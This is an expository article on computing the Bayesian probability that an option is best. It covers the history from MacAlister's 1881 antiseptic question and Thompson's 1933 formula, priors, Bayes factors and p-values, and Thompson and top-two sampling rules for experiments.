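# The probability that an option is best: how to compute it and how far it can guide experiments and choices

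## What it means for an option to be probably best

The probability that an option is best is a Bayesian measure of how strongly a set of trial results supports that option over all the others. The options may be drugs, layouts for a web page, job-search programmes or simulated aircraft designs. Each has a long-run average result, called its mean, which the experimenter can learn about only through trials. A single trial is weak evidence of the mean, since a good drug fails some patients and a poor web page still sells to some visitors. Statisticians and operations researchers call the problem of choosing among such options "ranking and selection". Machine-learning researchers call it the "multi-armed bandit", after a slot machine with several levers, and call each option an arm.

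Here and below, the "best" option is the one with the best average result. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 60% of patients and another in 59%. With enough data, an experimenter can be almost certain that the first is best. Yet if one patient takes each treatment, the patient on the first has the better result only about 25% of the time and the worse result about 24% of the time; otherwise their results are the same. Hayden and Armitage (2025), in *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors*, observe from their work at the car marketplace Autotrader that people who ask whether a new design beats the old one instinctively switch to comparing averages.

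### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over each mean's possible values before any trials. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior density at each value by the probability of the observed results if that value were the true one, then rescaling so that the total probability is one.

When every trial ends in success or failure, an option's mean is its success rate θ, between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, with density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat, with the same density at every success rate. A record of S successes and F failures has probability proportional to θ^S × (1−θ)^F. Multiplying the prior by this probability adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α + S, β + F), with mean (α + S)/(α + β + S + F).

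Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three options and flat priors. The experimenter has tried options 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and option 3 only five times, with 2 successes. The posteriors are Beta(601, 401), Beta(401, 601) and Beta(3, 4). Those for options 1 and 2 are narrow spikes near 0.6 and 0.4, while the one for option 3 spreads over most of the range around a mean of 0.43. The probabilities of being best come to about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Option 3 has a lower estimated success rate than option 1, and its 0.18 reflects how little anyone has learned about it: that is roughly the share of its posterior that lies above 0.6. (The tutorial's graph shows option 3 as Beta(4, 6), for which the figure would be nearer 0.10.)

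For measurements such as blood pressure or revenue, the usual model is a normal distribution around the unknown mean. Take the variance of a single result, σ², as known, and let the prior for the mean be normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, express the weight of the prior as an equivalent number of observations, n₀ = σ²/σ₀². After n trials with average x̄, the posterior is normal with

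mean (n₀μ₀ + n x̄)/(n₀ + n) and variance σ²/(n₀ + n).

Suppose single results have a standard deviation of 100, the prior centres on 0 with the weight of 5 observations, and 20 trials average 30. The posterior mean is then 24 and the posterior standard deviation is 20. The prior has moved the estimate a fifth of the way from 30 towards zero. After 500 trials with the same average, it would move the estimate only about 1% of the way. When the variance is also unknown, a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, replaces the normal. Libin, Verstraeten and colleagues used that version in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) to compare ways of allocating vaccine in a simulated pandemic.

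### Two options

The probability of superiority is the posterior probability that one named option's mean exceeds another's. Let the posteriors for μ₁ and μ₂ be independent and normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is then also normal, with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and the probability that it is positive is

P(μ₁ > μ₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

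Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Numerical Computation of Stochastic Inequality Probabilities* (Cook, 2003) gives the same derivation for use in designing clinical trials.

Suppose a company shows version A of a page to 1,250 people, of whom 650 buy, and version B to another 1,250, of whom 625 buy. The purchase rates are 0.52 and 0.50. With samples this large the Beta posteriors are close to normal, each with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the difference has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.02. The probability that A is better is Φ(1), or about 0.84.

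The formula assumes that the posteriors are independent, which they are when the priors are independent and a trial of one option carries no information about the others. This holds even if the experimenter used earlier results to choose which option to try next. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) proves that the posterior still splits into a separate normal for each option. The posteriors are often not independent in models that estimate all the means jointly, such as the one used to rank grant proposals in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021). The variance of the difference between two means is then the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

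Beta posteriors have no equally simple formula in general. Cook (2009), in *Exact calculation of inequality probabilities*, lists the special cases that do have an exact one, among them any case where one of the four parameters is a whole number. Flat priors and simple counts always meet that condition, and Thompson published an exact sum for them in 1933. Otherwise the experimenter integrates numerically. The integral extends easily to a stricter question, whether X exceeds Y by more than some margin d. For early cancer trials, *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) uses

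P(X − Y > d) = ∫ f_X(x) F_Y(x − d) dx,

where f_X is the density of X and F_Y(x − d) is the probability that Y lies below x − d.

### Many options

With more than two options, the quantity of interest is an option's probability of being best, which is the posterior probability that its mean exceeds the means of all the others. Pairwise probabilities alone do not determine it. If three options have identical, independent posteriors, each has probability 1/2 of beating either rival and probability 1/3 of being best. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 1/4, which is wrong because the comparisons are not independent. If μ₁ exceeds μ₂, then μ₁ is probably relatively high, which makes it more likely to exceed μ₃ too.

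For independent options there is a way round this. Fix μ₁ at some value x. Given that value, the comparisons no longer overlap, and the probability that all the other means lie below x is the product of their distribution functions. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(μ₁ is the highest) = ∫ f₁(x) F₂(x) F₃(x) ⋯ F_k(x) dx.

Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, notes that the formula saves a lot of computation because it needs an integral over one dimension instead of the k dimensions in the definition. The probabilities for all the options add up to one, even when two options are in truth identical, because continuous posteriors give no probability to an exact tie.

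Simulation is more general and also works when the posteriors are correlated. Each of N draws takes one value for every mean from the joint posterior and records which is highest. The share of draws in which an option is highest estimates its probability of being best, p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.84 and 10,000 draws, this is about 0.004, which is precise enough for most decisions. The relative error is larger for small probabilities. At p = 0.001, an option would be highest in about ten of 10,000 draws, and the standard error would be about a third of the estimate. More draws make the estimate of p more precise, but only more trials can add evidence about the options.

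When the integral is available, computing it is usually much faster than simulation. In Cook's timings, 100,000 comparisons of two Beta distributions took 808 seconds by simulation and 0.28 seconds by numerical integration, at a target accuracy of 0.01. The computer was old, but the ratio still matters to people who plan trials by simulating them, since they may need millions of these probabilities.

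### How much a wrong choice would cost

The probability that an option is best doesn't measure the size of the difference between options. Hayden and Armitage illustrate this with two experiments, each giving the new design a 95% chance of being better. In one, the posterior for the difference is much wider, and the remaining 5% covers much larger losses.

Expected loss puts the size back in. It is the average amount, under the posterior, by which the best option's mean exceeds that of the option chosen. Consider two options, and call the one with the higher posterior mean the leader. Let the leader's advantage be normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and write it as m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Adopting the leader costs nothing when the advantage is positive. When it is negative, which happens if Z < −m/s, the cost is −(m + sZ). Averaging that cost gives −mΦ(−m/s)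 from the constant part and sφ(m/s) from the random part, where φ is the standard normal density. Together,

expected loss = s[φ(m/s) − (m/s)Φ(−m/s)].

For the two web pages, m = s = 0.02. The bracket is 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833, so the expected loss from adopting version A is about 0.0017, or 1.7 sales per thousand visitors. The loss is small even though there is a 16% chance that A is the worse version, because in most of the cases where B is better, it is better by very little.

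If m and s were both ten times larger, the probability would still be 0.84, but the expected loss would rise to 0.017. A leader with m = 0.0002 and s = 0.002 has only a 0.54 probability of being best, but its expected loss is 0.0007, less than half that of version A. Someone who insisted on a high probability would therefore reject this leader, even though it is the safer choice.

For any number of options, the expected loss from adopting one is the posterior average of the highest true mean minus that option's own posterior mean. The first term is the same for every option, so the option with the highest posterior mean always has the smallest expected loss. With two options whose posteriors are normal, that option is also more likely to be best. With other posteriors, or with more than two options, a different option may be more likely to be best.

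### Adopting, trying and stopping

An experimenter must decide which option to adopt, which to try next and when to stop. Chick and colleagues call the rules for these decisions selection, allocation and stopping rules. The same posterior informs all three, but the option to adopt can differ from the one to try next.

In the tutorial's three-option example, option 1 is the best choice for anyone who must adopt one today, because it has the highest posterior mean. Another trial would teach almost nothing about option 1, which has already had a thousand, and option 2 has practically no chance of being best, so option 3 is the one to learn about. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) uses the expected-loss formula to calculate the average amount by which a trailing option might exceed the leader. The term sφ(m/s) keeps an uncertain option in contention even when its posterior mean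 is lower. Thompson sampling, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) identifies as the earliest rule for adapting a trial to its results, tries each option with probability equal to its probability of being best. Here it would give option 1 about 82% of the next trials and option 3 the other 18%. Whether that division is sensible depends on the purpose of the trials, and whether to run any more depends on their cost and on the value of information, which is how much they can be expected to improve the final choice.

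Kasy (2026), in the Oxford lecture slides *Experiments for policy choice*, distinguishes three aims an experiment can have: estimating effects precisely, doing well by its participants, and picking a good policy for afterwards. The last two aims correspond to two kinds of regret. In-trial regret is the loss during the experiment from assigning some trials to inferior options. Final regret is how far the option adopted afterwards falls short of the truly best one. If the true purchase rates are 0.52 for version A of the page and 0.50 for version B, showing B to 1,250 people loses about 25 sales, which is the in-trial regret. The final regret is zero if the company adopts A, and 0.02 sales per visitor for as long as it keeps the page if it adopts B. Nobody can observe final regret, because the true means stay unknown. Expected loss is the average of final regret under the posterior.

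*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses the examples of a severe disease and a cosmetic cream to show when each kind of regret matters. Patients in a trial for the disease need the right treatment now, so in-trial regret counts heavily. The cream's maker cares about the formula that goes on sale, and it hardly matters if a few testers get a worse one.

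An experimenter cannot in general minimise both in-trial regret and final regret. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for three or more yes/no options with different success rates, a tight upper limit on in-trial regret implies a lower limit on final regret. The best rules for keeping in-trial regret low let it grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so they give inferior options very few trials. Their final regret can then shrink no faster than a power of the number of trials, whereas dividing the trials equally makes it shrink exponentially. These rates describe long experiments, and Bubeck and colleagues found that over small or moderate numbers of trials, rules designed for low in-trial regret can still end with the better choice.

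## Two treatments: MacAlister's question of 1881 and Thompson's formula of 1933

In 1881 Donald MacAlister, a Scottish mathematician and physician, set a problem for readers of the *Educational Times*. Of ten patients treated with the surgeon Joseph Lister's antiseptic dressings, seven did well and three suffered blood-poisoning. Of fourteen patients with ordinary dressings, nine did well and five suffered blood-poisoning. MacAlister asked, "what are the odds that the success of Lister's method was due to chance?" *What Are the Odds?* (Jamil, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) describes this as one of the earliest problems about comparing two proportions in small samples.

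The observed success rates are 70% and 64%. Starting from independent flat priors, MacAlister put the probability that Lister's method has the higher true success rate at 0.59825. He concluded that one could wager "nearly 3 to 2" that the difference was not due to chance.

MacAlister took his method from Carl Liebermeister, a German professor of medicine who had published it in 1877. According to Held and Matthews in *Paradigm lost*, medical statisticians of the time used a formula that was reliable only for large samples, and many wanted a probability of at least 99.53% before they would rule out chance. Liebermeister thought the threshold arbitrary and the neglect of small studies wasteful. In one of his examples, 10 of 12 malaria patients were free of fever three days after taking quinine, compared with 2 of 12 who did not take it. With only these 24 patients, his formula gave a 99.94%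 probability that the difference was real.

Liebermeister also saw that the probability alone doesn't determine what to do. In another example, 22% of 300 patients died in one group and 16% of 300 in the other, and his formula gave a probability of about 97% that the difference was real. If the lower rate came from a barrack hospital, he would build another when that was easy, and wait for more data when it was difficult and nothing was urgent.

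### The exact answer by counting

The posteriors for MacAlister's data are Beta(8, 4) for Lister's method and Beta(10, 6) for ordinary dressings. Their means are 0.667 and 0.625, and their standard deviations are 0.131 and 0.117. If both were normal, the difference would have mean 0.042 and standard deviation 0.176, and the probability that Lister's method is better would be Φ(0.237), or 0.594.

The exact answer comes from the finite sum that William R. Thompson, an American researcher, published in 1933, apparently without knowing of Liebermeister. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restates it and connects it with drawing balls from a box. Let treatment A have S_A successes and F_A failures in n_A trials, and use the same notation for B. With independent flat priors,

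P(θ_A > θ_B) = Σ C(F_A + j, F_A) × C(S_A + n_B + 1 − j, S_A) / C(n_A + n_B + 2, n_A + 1),

where the sum runs from j = 0 to j = F_B, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

The formula can be explained using points scattered at random between 0 and 1. If there are n + 1 points, the position of the (F + 1)th from the left has a Beta(F + 1, S + 1) distribution, which is also the posterior distribution of a treatment's failure rate after F failures and S successes. With 11 white points for Lister's method and 15 black points for ordinary dressings, the position of the fourth white point has the distribution of the failure rate with Lister's method, and that of the sixth black point has the distribution of the failure rate with ordinary dressings. The probability that Lister's method is better is therefore the probability that the fourth white point lies to the left of the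 sixth black one.

This depends only on the order of the colours. There are C(26, 11) = 7,726,160 possible orders, all equally likely. In the formula, j is the number of black points to the left of the fourth white one, and it can be anything from 0 to 5. The first factor counts the ways to arrange those j black points among the first three white ones. The second counts the ways to arrange everything to the right. For j = 0 to 5 the products are 170,544, 465,120, 775,200, 1,007,760, 1,113,840 and 1,089,088. They add up to 4,621,552, so the probability is 0.5982. (MacAlister's fourth and fifth decimals were slightly off.)

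Here the normal approximation is off by less than half a percentage point. It is less accurate in the tails. If one treatment succeeds in all three of its trials and the other fails in all three, the exact probability that the first is better is 69/70, or 0.986, but the approximation gives 0.995. An experimenter who had decided to stop at 0.99 would stop too early if they used the approximation.

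In *Thompson, Ulam, or Gauss?*, Kaddaj, Pin and colleagues (2024) found that such errors in the normal approximation could raise the rate of false positives in simulated trials and reduce the chance of detecting a real difference. They also extended the exact calculation to any number of treatments. With two treatments, it ran up to 12 times faster than the normal approximation and 2,290 times faster than simulation. Trial teams still rarely use the exact calculation.

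### What the prior contributes

One reader, Elizabeth Blackwood, objected to MacAlister's answer. She wrote that he would be less satisfied with it if Lister were a superstitious old woman who was good at dressing wounds and trusted in charms, rather than an eminent scientist. MacAlister replied that no symbol in his solution stood for Lister's science, and that he could put "Mumbo Jumbo" in Lister's place without changing a step. He was right, but this was what Blackwood was objecting to, since flat priors leave out everything anyone knew about germs, charms or dressings before the 24 patients.

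They also assume that the two success rates probably differ widely. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* points out that two independent flat priors give the difference between the rates a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, although drugs that reach large trials typically change the rate by a few points. Before any patient is treated, these priors give a 72% chance that the rates differ by more than 15 points.

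The Dutch surgeon Johannes Korteweg had attacked Liebermeister on similar grounds in 1877. Suppose doctors try 100 new drugs that have no effect. By luck, perhaps ten will look good enough to report. Korteweg wrote that Liebermeister picks the best-looking of the ten and bets 100 to 1 that its success is not due to chance. The formula is correct given its prior, but the prior is wrong for a drug from this group. A prior that reflected how rarely new drugs work would lower the odds that any of them is effective.

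Changing the shape of the two priors has a modest effect if they remain independent. The Haldane prior, which adds nothing to the observed successes and failures, gives 0.628 for Lister's method instead of 0.598. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives a value between these two.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, asks whether English or Scottish cattle have the higher rate of infection with some virus. Suppose someone learns that the English rate is 80% before testing any Scottish cattle. With independent flat priors, the probability that the English rate is higher becomes 0.8, because a flat prior gives the Scottish rate only a 20% chance of exceeding 80%. Most people would instead expect the Scottish rate to be high too, and would still be nearly undecided about which is higher.

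Howard builds this expectation into the prior by working with the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). Given the log-odds of one success rate, the log-odds of the other follow a normal distribution centred on that value, with standard deviation σ. A small σ means a strong belief that the rates are close. He suggests σ = 1 as a standard choice, which isn't a strong belief, because someone who knew that one rate was 80% would be 95% sure only that the other lay between 36% and 97%.

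The table shows some of Howard's results as percentages. The four middle columns give the posterior probability that the treatment with the better record is actually worse, and the last column gives the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, discussed below.

| Successes in the two groups | Independent flat priors | Dependent, σ = 2 | Dependent, σ = 1 | Dependent, σ = ½ | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
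| 0 of 3 and 3 of 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 23.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 of 18 and 7 of 12 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 of 100 and 30 of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 7.1 |

With six patients, the chance of being wrong depends heavily on the prior. After the same perfect split, it is 1.4% or 23.5%, depending on how close the reader expected the two rates to be. With 200 patients, the range narrows to between 5.2% and 8.5%. For MacAlister's data, a normal approximation with σ = 1 gives a probability of about 0.6, much the same as before, because his result was so close to even that a more cautious prior could lower the probability only slightly.

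A dependent prior surely describes two dressings on similar wounds better than an independent one. The patients' general health and the cleanliness of the ward affect both success rates, so you can learn something about one rate from the other. People often choose flat priors to be cautious, but in small trials flat priors make the analysis less cautious. Howard observes that an informative prior is the conservative choice in this problem.

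### Better, or any different?

Jamil and colleagues argue that MacAlister never answered his own question about chance. His odds of 3 to 2 compare the probability that Lister's method is better with the probability that it is worse. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the two methods are equally good and chance alone produced the difference in results, because continuous priors give an exact tie zero probability.

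Anyone who thinks the two treatments could be exactly equal must give that possibility some probability at the start. Jeffreys (1935) took up this kind of problem in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, asking when a difference between two samples is significant. The usual tool today is the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

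In MacAlister's data, one method had 7 successes in 10 and the other had 9 in 14. If both methods share one success rate, with a flat prior, the probability of exactly these counts is 0.0131. If each has its own independent rate with a flat prior, all eleven possible counts in the first group are equally likely, and so are all fifteen in the second, so the probability is 1/11 × 1/15, or 0.0061. The data are therefore 2.2 times as probable under equality. Jamil and colleagues compare equality with the narrower hypothesis that Lister's method is better. The data are slightly more probable under that hypothesis than under two unrestricted rates, so the factor in favour of equality falls to 1.8. With a different prior, which makes the two rates dependent, they get 2.3.

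Now put the pieces together. Give equality a prior probability of one half, and spread the other half over unequal rates with independent flat priors. The posterior probabilities are

- 68% that the two methods are equally good,
- 19% that Lister's method is better,
- 13% that it is worse.

The odds of better against worse are still about 3 to 2, as MacAlister found, and the odds of some difference against none are about 1 to 2. Both come from the same 24 patients, and they don't conflict. A split of ten patients against fourteen is very weak evidence about which treatment is better. It is also no reason to abandon equality for a hypothesis that made very large differences likely, since no such difference appeared.

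One weakness of the Bayes factor is that its value depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. If the prior for unequal rates allowed only differences of a few percentage points, both hypotheses would predict nearly the same results, and the factor would be close to 1. The result of 2 to 1 for chance therefore depends partly on the flat priors. It is not strong evidence that antiseptics do nothing, and Jamil and colleagues themselves call it inconclusive.

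Whether to include the possibility that the two success rates are equal depends on the subject. Howard leaves it out for two treatments that work in different ways, since nobody expects their success rates to be exactly the same. He would take it seriously when comparing a homeopathic remedy with a placebo, or in a test of extrasensory perception. It doesn't affect the decision of a surgeon choosing between two dressings that cost the same. If the dressings are equally good, either will do, and the remaining probability, 19% against 13%, still favours Lister. Whether any difference exists matters when one dressing costs more, or when someone wants to know if the theory behind it is true.

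With more data, the two questions usually get similar answers, though the numbers can still differ greatly. Jamil and colleagues analyse a study in which 328 of 351 students who took a course in learning strategies returned to college the next year, compared with 300 of 351 matched students who did not take it. With independent flat priors, the probability that the course group has the lower true rate is about 3 in 10,000. The Bayes factor for "higher" over "equal" is about 46. Someone who initially considered "higher" and "equal" equally likely, and the only possibilities, would still give "equal" a probability of about 2%, roughly seventy times the 3 in 10,000.

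### The link to one-sided p-values

Most medical papers report a p-value instead of a posterior probability. A one-sided p-value is the probability, if the two treatments were equally good, of a result at least as favourable to the apparent winner as the one observed. Although it assumes equality and concerns hypothetical data, in one important case it corresponds exactly to the probability of superiority.

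Let d be the observed difference between two averages, normally distributed around the true difference δ with known standard error s. If δ were zero, the probability of a difference of d or more would be 1 − Φ(d/s), which is the one-sided p-value. With a flat prior on δ, the posterior is normal with mean d and standard deviation s, so the probability that δ is below zero is Φ(−d/s), which is the same number. They are equal because the normal curve depends only on the distance between d and δ, so the area beyond d under a curve centred at zero equals the area below zero under a curve centred at d. The probability of superiority is therefore one minus the one-sided p-value.

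For counts of successes and failures, the match is close but not exact. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small samples, holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as favourably to the apparent winner. Howard recounts Patricia Altham's 1969 result that, with independent flat priors, the posterior probability that the apparent winner is really worse equals the p-value from Fisher's test on an altered table. The altered table has one extra success for the winner and one extra failure for the loser.

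For MacAlister's data, the altered table has 8 successes and 3 failures with Lister's method, and 9 successes and 6 failures with ordinary dressings. Fisher's test on this table gives a p-value of 0.402, which is exactly the posterior probability that Lister's method is worse. On the real table the p-value is 0.561. Someone who took one minus that p-value as the probability that Lister's method is better would get 0.44, and would conclude that Lister's method is probably worse even though it has the better record.

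The gap arises because the p-value includes the full probability of the observed result, which is large in a small table (here 0.33). Some statisticians count only half of it, which lowers the p-value to 0.398, close to the Bayesian 0.402. Altham also found the prior that reproduces Fisher's test on the original table. That prior favours the treatment with the worse record, so hardly anyone would choose it deliberately.

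Where the match holds, a p-value has the interpretation that many readers wrongly give to all p-values. In the normal case, a one-sided p-value of 0.05 does mean a 95% probability of superiority for someone whose prior was flat. The probability is lower for someone who expected small differences. If the prior for δ is normal around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error s, the same data give a probability of 0.88. George Casella and Roger Berger showed in 1987 that, for many classes of priors that favour neither side, the p-value is the lowest posterior probability that any prior in the class can give to the losing side, so the probability of superiority is at most one minus the p-value. The match also fails when equality has a positive prior probability, as happened with MacAlister's data.

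Changing the plan of the experiment can also change the p-value without changing the posterior probability. In Howard's example, one group has 3 successes in 18 trials and the other has 7 in 12. If the experimenter fixed the group sizes beforehand, one standard calculation gives a p-value of 1.23%. If the experimenter instead kept sampling until one group had three successes and the other had seven, the p-value is 0.90% for the same results. The posterior probability stays the same because Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the results that occurred. The posterior probability is therefore convenient for experiments like the one Thompson considered, in which the results determine who gets which treatment next.

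### From a probability to an assignment

Thompson wrote in 1935 that doctors with two promising treatments could use both equally up to a certain point and then reject one completely. He wanted them to use the evidence from the start. In his 1933 paper, quoted in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, he wrote of saving patients "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

Let P be the probability that treatment A is better, and Q = 1 − P the probability that B is. Thompson considered rules that give A to a share f(P) of patients, rising with P, and give B to the rest. The probability that A is worse and a patient gets it is Q f(P), and the probability that B is worse and a patient gets it is P(1 − f(P)). Thompson chose to make these two risks equal. Since P + Q = 1, this gives f(P) = P, the rule now called Thompson sampling. After MacAlister's 24 patients, the rule would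 give the next patient Lister's method with probability 0.598.

Calculating P after every patient was hard work in the 1930s, so Thompson built a machine that made the calculation unnecessary. He bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and put in bearing balls. For each treatment he used one more ball than the number of times it had been tried, and he dulled one treatment's balls with copper sulphate to tell them apart. When he shook the box, the balls lined up along its long side in random order. He counted each treatment's balls from the left and chose the treatment whose count first exceeded its number of failures. This is equivalent to the experiment with white and black points, so this method selects each treatment with exactly the probability that it is the better one.

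Thompson tested the box on imaginary treatments whose failure rates he set himself. With failure rates of 1/2 and 1/4, two runs of 100 trials each used the worse treatment 10 and 13 times, compared with 50 under an equal division. With rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the figures were 23 and 14. He also started some runs with a record that favoured the wrong treatment, and was pleased at how quickly the box reversed that advantage. A few runs with large differences in failure rates are weak evidence for the method, but they were perhaps the first simulations of an adaptive trial.

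Thompson extended the method to more than two treatments, with one kind of ball for each. He derived a formula for the shares from the pairwise probabilities, but rightly admitted that he could not say the result was each treatment's probability of being best. He did not know that the box itself gives exactly that probability, as the chance that a treatment's critical ball comes first. The position of each critical ball behaves like an independent draw from the posterior for that treatment's failure rate, whatever the number of treatments, so the treatment whose ball comes first is the best in that draw.

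Thompson's rule works with any prior, including one that allows for the treatments being equally good. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) uses such a prior to make the assignments less extreme. The method divides patients equally if equality is certain and is the same as Thompson's if equality is impossible. In the calculation above, the probability was 68% that the treatments are equal, 19% that Lister's method is better and 13% that it is worse. Splitting the 68% evenly would give Lister's method to 53% of the next patients instead of 60%.

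Equal risks are a poor reason for Thompson's rule, although they sound fair. Suppose there is one patient left to treat, and treatment A is better with probability 0.7. The rule picks A 70% of the time and is then right with probability 0.7. It picks B 30% of the time and is then right with probability 0.3. Overall, it is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, while always choosing A is right with probability 0.7. Thompson gave the total risk of his rule as 2PQ, which is 0.42 here, compared with 0.3 for always choosing A. In general, the rule is right with probability P² + Q², which never exceeds the larger of P and Q.

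Even when a hundred patients are treated at once, giving all of them A is better on average than splitting them between A and B. If A has a 70% chance of being the better treatment and everybody gets it, then on average 70 patients get the better treatment. If 70 get A and 30 get B, the average is 58. Splitting them does prevent the outcome in which everybody gets the worse treatment, and someone might value that for its own sake.

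The chance of improving the choice for later patients can justify giving a patient the less promising treatment. For example, if treatment A is known to succeed 60% of the time and a new treatment B has a flat prior on its success rate, then B's expected success rate is 0.5 and the probability that it is better than A is 0.4. For a single patient, A is the right choice, because B's expected success rate is 0.1 lower.

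Now suppose N more patients follow. If B succeeds with the first patient, its posterior is Beta(2, 1) with mean 0.667, which is above A's 0.6, so all the later patients should get B. If it fails, they should get A. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the average gain for each later patient is half of 0.067, or 0.033. With three later patients, the total gain equals the expected loss from trying B on the first patient. With four or more, it is worth trying B, even if nobody learns anything from the later ones. A doctor who always gave the treatment with the higher current mean would give A forever and never find out whether B was better. This policy loses an expected 0.08 of a success per patient.

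So the case for exploring depends on how many patients are still to come, but Thompson's rule ignores their number. It gives B to the first patient with probability 0.4 whether one more patient will follow or a million. The best decision in this example is to give A if fewer than three will follow and B if more than three will, with no randomness. Thompson's rule is attractive because it keeps trying B while B still has a fair chance of being better, and it needs only the present posterior. Over a long series it moves towards the better treatment, at a rate that depends on how much the two differ.

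## Russo's five designs: dividing trials between the leading candidates

Thompson sampling soon gives most trials to the best option, but it takes a long time to establish that this option is best. Russo shows this by simulating an experiment on five designs, such as versions of a web page, that succeed in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of trials. The experimenter doesn't know these rates and starts with an independent flat prior for each. After every trial, the experimenter updates the posterior and calculates each design's probability of being best. The experiment ends when one of these probabilities reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95 or 0.99, and the aim is to reach that level in as few trials as possible.

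### Why Thompson sampling is slow to confirm a winner

Once design 5 has a 0.95 probability of being best, Thompson sampling tries one of the other four designs only about once in 20 trials. By then design 5 has usually had many more trials than the others, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about them, and another trial of design 5 adds little. The experimenter therefore waits about 20 trials for each useful result, or about 100 when the probability reaches 0.99.

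A rough calculation shows the effect in the long run. Suppose single results are normal with standard deviation σ, the experimenter already knows the best option's mean precisely, and one rival's mean is lower by Δ. After m trials of the rival, the posterior for its mean has standard deviation σ/√m, and the probability that the rival is really the best is roughly exp(−mΔ²/(2σ²)). Thompson sampling gives it the next trial with this same probability. The more evidence there is against the rival, the more slowly new evidence arrives. If m grows at this rate as the total number of trials n increases, then for large n

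m ≈ (2σ²/Δ²) × ln n,

and the probability that the rival is best has fallen only to about 2σ²/(nΔ²).

In-trial regret stays low because the number of trials given to the rival grows only with the logarithm of n. Each of those trials loses Δ on average, so the total loss is about (2σ²/Δ) × ln n. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that performs well whatever the true means are can do better than this in the long run. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) restates this limit, which Thompson sampling reaches. For Russo's five designs, the corresponding formula for yes/no results gives a loss of about 10 × ln n successes, so making the experiment ten times longer adds only about 23 successes to the loss. Dividing the trials equally among the designs loses 0.2 successes per trial, or 2,000 in 10,000 trials.

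For confirming a winner, however, 1/n is a very slow rate for the probability of error to shrink. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% takes about ten times as many trials, and cutting it to 0.05% takes a hundred times as many. If the probability shrank exponentially, each tenfold cut would take the same number of extra trials. Expected improvement, another popular rule, has the same weakness, because the number of trials it gives the rivals also grows only logarithmically.

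### Three ways to choose a challenger

Russo's three rules prevent the apparent best option from getting nearly every trial. Each rule picks an apparent best option and a challenger, then tries the apparent best with probability β and the challenger with probability 1 − β. Russo usually sets β to 1/2.

Top-two probability sampling calculates every option's probability of being best. The option with the highest probability is the apparent best, and the one with the second highest is the challenger.

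Top-two value sampling instead ranks the options by expected advantage. An option's expected advantage is the posterior average of how much its mean exceeds the highest mean among the others, counting zero when the option is not the best. It equals the expected loss from removing the option, assuming the experimenter will later learn all the true means and pick the best option available. An option with a small chance of being much better can therefore rank above one with a larger chance of being slightly better.

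Top-two Thompson sampling needs no probabilities of being best, only random draws from the posterior:

1. Draw one value for every mean, and note which option has the highest.
2. With probability β, try that option.
3. Otherwise, keep making new draws until a different option has the highest value, and try that one.

Suppose the probabilities of being best are 0.95 for design 5, 0.04 for design 4 and 0.01 for design 3. Thompson sampling would give them 95%, 4% and 1% of the next trials. With β = 1/2, top-two probability sampling would split the trials equally between designs 5 and 4. Top-two Thompson sampling would give about 50% to design 5, 40% to design 4 and 10% to design 3, because its repeated draws select the challenger in proportion to its probability of being best. Exploration sampling, which an experiment in India used, gives almost the same division.

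### What the simulation found

All three top-two rules, with β = 1/2, needed fewer than half as many trials as equal allocation to reach the same probability. Top-two probability sampling was slightly slower than the other two. Ordinary Thompson sampling reached low probabilities about as quickly as top-two Thompson sampling, but it needed over 60% more trials to reach 0.95 and over 250% more to reach 0.99. Russo left it out of the comparison at 0.999 because it would have taken too many trials.

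The top-two rules gave about half the trials to design 5, the best design, and most of the rest to design 4, with fewer for each design further from the best. Equal allocation produced far more evidence against design 1 than against design 4. Most of its trials of design 1 were wasted, because design 4 is the one an experimenter is likely to mistake for the best. The top-two rules ended with about equally strong evidence against each of the other four designs, although they don't explicitly require this.

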